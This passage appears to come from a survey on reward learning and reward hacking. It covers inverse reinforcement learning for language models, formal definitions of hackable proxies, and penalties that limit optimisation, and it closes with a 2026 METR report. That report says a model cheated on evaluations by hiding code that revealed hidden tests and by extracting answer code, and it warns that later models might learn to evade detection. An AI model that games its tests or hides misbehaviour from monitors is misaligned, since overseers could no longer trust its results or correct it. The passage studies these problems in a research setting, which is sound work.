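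Mostly, however, reward optimisation spread without reward learning. DeepSeek rewarded the experimental version using rules that checked the final answer and its format. The company wrote that it avoided a learned reward model there partly because such a model may be prone to reward hacking at that scale. When a program can check the answer, nobody has to infer a reward from human data, so results on partial identifiability and human error do not apply. The same is true of Skalse's chess example, since the rules of chess determine who won. His argument shows that reward optimisation matters, but it supports the importance of reward learning only if many important goals have no such rules. That is plausible for advice, writing or long projects with several aims, where developers still rely on human or model judgements. His questions about distances between rewards and about optimising the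 wrong reward remain relevant to written rewards.

His reasons for concentrating on IRL are harder to reconcile with his own results. Behaviour is far more plentiful than ratings, so IRL would be very valuable if it worked, and he also saw it as a hard problem that would help refine the theory. But he wrote that if errors in the inferred reward are not roughly proportional to errors in the model of behaviour, "we should probably give up on IRL", and the 2024 theorems show that in the worst case they are not. Skalse and Abate had drawn the milder conclusion that people should use IRL cautiously and inspect what it learns. Only a result about typical cases could decide between the two conclusions.

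Skalse thought that with a little more attention the field could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment", or how to specify what an AI system should do, in perhaps one to three years, a period that ends in early 2028. Most of the theorems still assume a single agent, a fully visible environment and unlimited data. The misspecification results for RLHF, the method developers use to learn rewards from people, are also less complete than those for IRL.

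## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

IRL needs an expert whose behaviour it can explain, such as the pilots and taxi drivers in older work. For a language model, the obvious choice is a body of good text, and the goal is a model that writes equally well. Some researchers have instead used a trained language model as the expert, to find out what objective it learned in training. Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorems cast doubt on both uses, but they don't establish how IRL performs on actual text.

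### Text as the demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning already learns from demonstrations. It raises the probability of each next token in a set of good answers, which is maximum likelihood training, known in robotics as behaviour cloning. A well-known problem in robotics is that a cloned policy makes a small mistake, ends up in a situation that no demonstration covers, and then makes more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, who showed that if a policy errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would meet, its total errors over $T$ steps can grow with $T^2\epsilon$. For a 100-token answer and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that would be one error per answer, compared with 0.01 if mistakes did not compound.

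Many IRL methods reduce this problem by matching the expert's occupancy measure, meaning how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action there. One common measure of the mismatch between an expert $E$ and a policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states, which for a language model are partial texts. Maximum likelihood minimises only the second part, the difference in next-token choices. IRL also trains the model to reach the same partial texts as the expert.

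Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a small change to ordinary fine-tuning. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that Garg and colleagues had published as IQ-Learn. They rewrote its objective so that the loss for each token $a$ of the expert's text is

$$\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a|s)$$

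where $v(s)$ is the estimated value of the text so far and $v(s')$ its value once the token is added. The last term is the usual fine-tuning loss, so setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives plain maximum likelihood. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token. Penalising its square pushes the token's probability to agree with the change in value, which is why the team calls it a temporal-difference regulariser.

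Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the value falls from 1.2 to 0.5 when the token is added. The bracket is then zero if the model gives the token a probability of about 50%, which is a log probability of −0.7. If the model gives the token 90%, the bracket is about 0.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ this adds roughly 0.035 to an ordinary loss of 0.105. The value after the token depends on what can follow it, so the loss on one token also reflects the rest of the text.

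The values are computed from the network's raw scores for the possible next tokens, through $v(s)=\log\sum_a e^{q(s,a)}$. Scores of 3 and 1 give two tokens the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101, but the values are 3.13 and 103.13. A pretrained model therefore starts with sensible preferences between tokens but arbitrary values. Potential shaping leaves this constant added to every score undetermined, and here training has to set it. Wulfmeier and colleagues considered adding safeguards for this step and found that they did not need them.

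The experiments used T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of summarisation, school mathematics problems and English-to-German translation. Accuracy improved slightly, and the models' answers became noticeably more varied. The translation results are the easiest to check because the paper gives scores for many values of $\lambda$. Plain fine-tuning reached 32.34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Among the IRL settings trained only on expert text, the one with the best development score reached 34.63 on the test set, and the weakest reached 33.69. The method required modest extra computation, with an update taking 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest T5 model and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest.

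Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an older approach, did worse. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for passing as the expert. A language model can end its text at any point, which made training unstable. When the discriminator gave negative rewards, the model could learn to stop at once, and when the rewards were positive, it often wrote to the maximum length. Wulfmeier and colleagues stabilised GAIL on T5 by starting from a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

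In robotics, much of IRL's advantage over cloning comes from letting the learner act, make mistakes and learn to recover from them. But when the smallest T5 model also trained on its own samples, its answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. The team's explanation is that a model writing a single answer can only append tokens, so it can't return to the state before a mistake. They checked this in a toy problem where the agent took the wrong action 10% of the time. Training on its own behaviour raised the success rate by more than 11% if the agent could return from a wrong turn. If it couldn't, the difference was within the margin of error. An agent that edits files over many steps can undo its mistakes, so IRL may help more there, but the experiments covered only single answers.

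For anyone who wants to know the expert's goal, the learned reward matters more than the fine-tuned model. Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare it with, so they measured the rank correlation between its scores for answers and each task's usual metric. In the version that also trained on the model's own samples, the correlation was 0.64 for one summarisation metric, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Under plain fine-tuning, the correlations were all close to zero. The summarisation and translation metrics measure overlap with a reference text, so the correlations show that the reward favours answers resembling the reference, not that it captures what a reader wants. The team did not train another model on the learned reward.

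### A trained model as the expert

A company that trains a model with RLHF has a reward model on file, but outsiders usually don't. Even the company can't be sure that its model ended up pursuing what the reward model scored. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the objective from the trained model's outputs. Most of the team was at Imperial College London. They created a case in which they already knew the answer:

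1. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and used its score, with the sign reversed, as the true reward.
2. They used RLHF with this reward to make two small open models less toxic. The models belong to the Pythia family and have 70 million and 410 million parameters.
3. They treated non-toxic outputs from the trained model as expert behaviour and toxic outputs from the original model as inferior behaviour.
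4. They fitted a new reward that had to score the expert's text higher by a set margin, with a heavier penalty for getting the order wrong. It was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Their breakdown of errors on 500 held-out sentences gives lower accuracies. Half of these sentences were toxic, so guessing would give 50%. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the harmless sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the harmless sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or 84.6% overall.

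They also reran RLHF from the same starting models, using the recovered rewards. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the smaller model's probability of a toxic answer was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after the original RLHF and 6.2% with the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The larger model's match is weak evidence, because the original RLHF had barely changed that model.

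The method failed when the original RLHF was poor, with the reward recovered from the smaller model classifying every test sentence as harmless. Joselowitz and colleagues present this as a useful diagnostic, since there is little to recover if training barely changed the model. But an auditor who did not know the true reward could not tell whether the training or the audit had failed.

Non-uniqueness also appeared in practice. Eight rewards from a single run classified text about equally well, yet some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That may be true when training a new model, but it is a drawback in an audit, which is meant to determine what one particular model is optimising.

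The larger problem is that the researchers chose in advance which property to look for. They sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting the reward, and for an unfamiliar model they recommend choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. An auditor can use the method to check for a suspected objective, but it is much less clear how anyone could use it to find one that nobody suspected, which is the more worrying case.

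Most of the same team published two follow-up papers in October 2025. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focused the fitting on pairs of outputs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They reported that the resulting rewards work better than those from standard IRL when used to train a model again. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) addressed non-uniqueness with Bayesian IRL, which gives a probability distribution over possible rewards. They showed that the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and used the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. Their training test was again toxicity reduction. The Bayesian approach is better than choosing one of eight rewards, but a narrow distribution only helps if the assumed model of behaviour is right.

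*IR$^3$* (2026) combines IRL with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to locate features in the recovered reward that correspond to reward hacking, so that developers can repair them. According to its literature review, IRL has rarely been used to audit models trained with RLHF.

### Language models that write the reward

Language models can also infer rewards. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model study demonstrations and write the reward as a short Python program, which a person can read and check. The work comes from Apple, where Silvia Sapora, who is affiliated with Oxford, was an intern.

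GRACE starts by showing the language model examples of expert behaviour and asking for a set of candidate programs. It gives each program $r$ a fitness score, which is high when the program rates expert states above states from random behaviour:

$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r(s))],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The language model then receives a program and the states that program scored incorrectly, and writes an improved version. Only the best programs go on to the next round. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best program so far, and its behaviour is added to the counterexamples. This reveals programs that give an agent high rewards without it doing the task.

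Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL and with PPO trained on the true reward. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Task | PPO with the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, many tasks at once (success rate) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| BabyAI, open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| BabyAI, open the matching door (new task) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| BabyAI, place between (new task) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
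| MuJoCo, Ant (return) | 6,239 | 5,521 | 5,707 |
| MuJoCo, Humanoid (return) | 6,455 | 6,521 | 5,809 |

On BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles, GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Part of that gap may come from the inputs, because GRACE's programs read a coded description of the grid, whereas GAIL's network processed images of it. GRACE was weakest on Humanoid, the walking robot with the most variables to track in the MuJoCo simulator. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long lists of numbers, and name large state spaces as the method's main limitation.

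They also tried a phone simulator, with tasks such as setting a timer. The recovered rewards separated expert demonstrations from the counterexamples perfectly, but this was an easy test because the counterexamples came from other apps, such as the calculator.

It is surprising that eight demonstrations are enough, given how many rewards fit any set of demonstrations. The language model helps by proposing only short, sensible programs, which rules out the contrived rewards that make IRL fail in theory. It may also recognise the task from its training data, since BabyAI's code is public. Sapora and colleagues added new puzzles to guard against this. Of the two in the table, GRACE's success rate was less than half of PPO's on one, and both failed almost completely on the other, so there is little evidence that GRACE can infer unfamiliar goals. If it relies heavily on the language model's knowledge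 of what people usually want, it will probably do worst when the expert's aims are unusual.

### What carries over and who uses it

Sun and van der Schaar, at Cambridge, define IRL broadly enough to include both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to fit human comparisons without training a separate reward model, since both infer an objective from human feedback. In their account, distribution matching carries over well to language models. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence in one direction, and adversarial imitation minimises it in the other, with a reward of $\log D-\log(1-D)$ for an answer that the discriminator rates as expert with probability $D$. An answer rated at 90% gets a reward of about 2.2, and one rated at 50% gets zero. Unlike imitation, an explicit reward also lets developers generate several answers and keep the one that scores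 highest.

Text generation has no unknown transitions, unlike much of robotics. Demonstrations are also less central than in earlier inverse reinforcement learning, because asking people to write ideal answers costs far more than asking them to choose between two. Where a program can check the answer, as in DeepSeek's mathematics training, that check replaces the learned reward.

The survey describes generalisation as the main remaining obstacle. A reward model has to judge prompts, answers and even language models unlike those in its training data.

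They sometimes apply the term IRL too broadly. For example, they present Prompt-OIRL as IRL, but it trains a network on records of which prompts led to correct answers, to predict whether a new combination of prompt and question will succeed. This is ordinary classification with known labels and does not require inferring a goal from behaviour.

Whether IRL is in commercial use depends on this choice of definition. If RLHF counts, companies have used IRL in their chatbots since 2022. If IRL means learning a reward from demonstrated behaviour, its commercial use is much less clear. Google DeepMind developed the fine-tuning method and Apple developed GRACE with a university intern, but neither company describes using its method in a product. A university group led most of the auditing work. Markus Wulfmeier and Matt Barnes, who worked on the DeepMind method, also worked on large-scale IRL for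 Google Maps, published in 2024, but route planning is much closer to the old taxi-driver studies than to language models. The auditing experiments by Joselowitz and colleagues used models with at most 410 million parameters, and their method may not work on the far larger models that companies sell.

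## Reward hacking theory and its use on language models

A reward that developers write by hand, fit to comparisons or recover with IRL is a proxy for what they want. Work on partial identifiability describes how far such a proxy can differ from the true reward. Theories of reward hacking describe what happens when strong optimisation exploits that difference.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

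Before 2022, researchers had long lists of reward hacking examples but no formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its return under the proxy $\tilde R$. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

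$$\tilde J(\pi)>\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi')$$

With a hackable proxy, switching from a policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic, which is worth 1 point, than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy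 of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 points, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite order.

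Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means that for some policy all small changes to its action probabilities are also allowed. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them rates every policy the same. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$:

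$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\eta^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards define different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that step. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because both sets contain open sets.

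For a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility theorem to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. On large policy sets, an imperfect model essentially always ranks some policy above one that does better in reality. A harmless imperfect model is not guaranteed to exist even for a finite list.

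Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. They acknowledged that their definition may be too strict, since a reward counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't imply that any particular training run will go wrong.

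### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Developers usually worry about a proxy that works well at first and then stops working. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure is no longer a good one once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explained the pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Most of the team, including Skalse, was at Oxford.

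In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Optimising a reward means moving through this solid as far as possible in the reward's direction. The angle between two rewards, after both are projected onto the space that policies can reach, measures how much they disagree. This angle belongs to the STARC family of distances, so potential shaping doesn't affect it.

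A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. A robot starts each step in the kitchen or the bedroom, chosen at random with equal probability. In the kitchen it can mop or wait, and in the bedroom it can vacuum or wait. Let $x$ be the share of kitchen visits on which it mops and $y$ the share of bedroom visits on which it vacuums. Every policy is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Mopping earns 2 points, but vacuuming loses 1 because someone is asleep. The designer overlooked the sleeper and gives 1 point for vacuuming, so the true reward is $2x-y$ and the proxy is $2x+y$.

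| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, acting at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot always mops | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| The proxy reaches its maximum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Starting from the centre, the proxy rises fastest when $x$ increases twice as fast as $y$. The true reward rises too, because the extra mopping outweighs the noise. The path hits the side of the square when the robot always mops. After that, the proxy can rise only through more vacuuming, which lowers the true reward.

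The same thing happens in larger problems. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward must rise at first. The path bends at each face it reaches, and the proxy then rises more slowly per unit of distance. Each bend may turn the path against the true reward, and this risk grows along the path. The true reward can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are about 53 and 27 degrees.

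Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. The designer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops at the first step where

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1})-\tilde J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|M\tilde R\|$$

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. On the right, $M$ is the projection, and $\|M\tilde R\|$ is the fastest gain possible in any direction. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.8, but along the side of the square the proxy gains at only 45% of the fastest rate, so the rule stops training at the second row of the table, where the true reward is highest. If the limit were 26 degrees, the rule would let training continue, because no reward that close to the proxy penalises vacuuming.

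The rule protects against every true reward within the limit, so it often stops too early. Suppose nobody is asleep, and mopping and vacuuming are each worth 1. With the limit still at 53 degrees, training stops at a true reward of 1.75 when it could have reached 2.

In a test on gridworlds, cliff-walking tasks, tree-shaped problems and random MDPs with up to 512 states, optimizing a proxy reward first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The proxies were blends of two randomly drawn rewards, so this figure is weak evidence of how often designers' own mistakes have the same effect. Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but it lost about 10% of the true reward on average in random MDPs and 44% in cliff-walking. The median loss in random MDPs was about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounts for most of the average loss there.

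Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. Developers would need an occupancy measure over texts, which they could only estimate from samples, and a trustworthy limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The rise and fall does occur in language models. Karwowski and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained language models against reward models fitted to a "gold standard" reward. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

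### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The 2022 definition covers nearly every proxy, including absurd ones. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would give terrible results, but few people would call that reward hacking, since the opposite was never a sensible proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy relative to a base policy, the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the reward. This could be ordinary human driving or, in RLHF, the language model after supervised fine-tuning.

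A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive the way people do. But self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

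Under this definition, a proxy can be very wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still used the stricter 2022 definition, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer one and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under it. This guarantee is weaker, because a policy only has to do no worse than the base policy.

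The new definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi$, scaled to add up to 1, $\pi_b$ the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. With returns on the same scale, every policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy can reach satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_b})}\right)$$

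The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_b}-1$ over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

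Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Keeping the right side of the inequality nonnegative rules out reward hacking but does not ensure improvement. They constructed cases where a better policy exists but the bound can never rise above zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares occupancy measures, while the one in RLHF applies KL divergence to the probabilities of actions. In a long task, a slight change in each action can lead to very different states. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has almost the same action probabilities, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures reveals this difference in outcomes. They also proved that almost no penalty based on action probabilities can provide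 a general guarantee like theirs.

The second difference is how fast the penalty grows. If the new policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is based on the logarithm, about 6.9, under KL divergence and on 999 under chi-squared. An optimiser can therefore produce a few very strange answers with a much smaller penalty under KL divergence.

They tested both changes in the traffic and insulin environments and in three others. One was a simulated pandemic, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. Another was a gridworld from DeepMind's 2017 suite, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all its tomatoes look watered. The last was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Occupancy measures have no simple formula in these settings, so they trained a discriminator, much as in GAIL, to estimate the divergence. The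 table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
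| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not run |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. The evidence for occupancy measures is strongest in the insulin environment, where penalties on actions produced no gain and the occupancy penalty captured most of the possible gain. In the pandemic environment, the occupancy penalty captured only about a tenth. The choice of variant also matters. In the traffic environment, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, far worse than a KL penalty on actions.

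The table makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it reports each one at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer cannot see. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes a good setting easier to find.

The evidence on RLHF is weaker. The chi-squared penalty beat KL by 0.13, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. Penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions there, because a chatbot that gives a single answer makes only one decision. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained agents over many turns or with tools. They also left out training on the true reward for RLHF, because with enough optimisation the agent could also hack the larger reward model that stood in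 for it.

### When the base policy is itself a guess

A penalty of this kind works only as well as the policy it keeps the agent close to. In RLHF, that policy is a model trained to predict what people would write. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued that staying close to a prediction of what a trusted person would do can be very different from staying close to what that person would actually do.

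Suppose a careful administrator would never delete the logs, but a model trained on the administrator's records gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000, because the records can't rule it out. An agent that always deletes the logs has a KL divergence from the model of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), but its divergence from the administrator is infinite.

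Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation of a person's behaviour is that they act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Past data cannot count against this explanation, and it takes only a little more code than the ordinary one. After the event, an agent can therefore follow a nearly reward-maximising policy at a KL cost of at most

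$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward to maximise, $E$ is the new event, $v$ is the target return, $\xi$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. More training data helps only by making the simplest new event harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues showed that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

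No real model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher that earned a reward whenever a sentiment classifier found the student's reply positive. The base policy was the original Mixtral. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for a whole 256-token conversation. This is stricter than the usual penalty on each token, which the agent could outweigh once it found a strategy with a high reward.

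With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the classifier reliably scored this silence as neutral (0.5). Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it used almost all of it to move towards silence and succeeded only part of the time.

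GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, chose the original Mixtral's transcripts over those of the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and over those of the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and grew for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues advised developers to track total KL divergence rather than KL divergence per token.

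The experiment by Cohen and colleagues used one base model and a crude reward. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. The results support the claim that simple, inhuman behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty. The theorem also requires reward-maximising behaviour to be generally simple, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the experiment does not show.

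Their alternative changes the base policy. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the set contains the correct model, which is highly likely in the theory, the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

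Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggested an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but did not endorse using it where a catastrophe is possible. In 2024 they wrote that no state-of-the-art language model used anything like it.

The chi-squared penalty would solve part of the problem. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1 produces a KL divergence of only 10 nats, but a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 148. The penalty might therefore have deterred the silent teacher, though neither paper tested this. It would still measure distance from the predictor, so it would offer little protection if the predictor gave a high probability to something the trusted person would never do.

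### Reward hacking in 2026

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
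|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to the Transformer newsletter's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

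The first and last rows show the gap between a true reward and its proxy, since passing the tests is only a proxy for solving the task within the rules. Here the proxy was a program. Rule-based checks like DeepSeek's replace the learned reward model, but an agent that can run code can attack those checks too. METR measured behaviour in a test and did not establish which training rewards had produced it. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

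Laidlaw and colleagues expected penalties on occupancy measures to matter most in long tasks with tools. When Laidlaw's and Cohen's groups wrote, the KL penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT was standard in RLHF. It is not publicly known whether any developer has since adopted chi-squared penalties on occupancy measures, the angle-based stopping rule or pessimistic imitation. Developers reveal little about how they train their models, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

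METR praised OpenAI for practices that help people notice reward hacking after it has appeared, whereas the academic remedies aim to prevent it during training. OpenAI avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to make the model less likely to learn to hide its intentions. It also monitored the model's use inside the company and shared incidents with METR. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, but warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that later models had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

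## Assistance games kept in their original form

In an assistance game, the agent is given no proxy reward and must infer the true reward from what the person does. Remedies for reward hacking, by contrast, start from a fixed proxy and limit how hard the agent may pursue it. Researchers at Berkeley and Princeton still study the game in its original form, in which a person and an assistant both act in a shared environment.

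### The formal game

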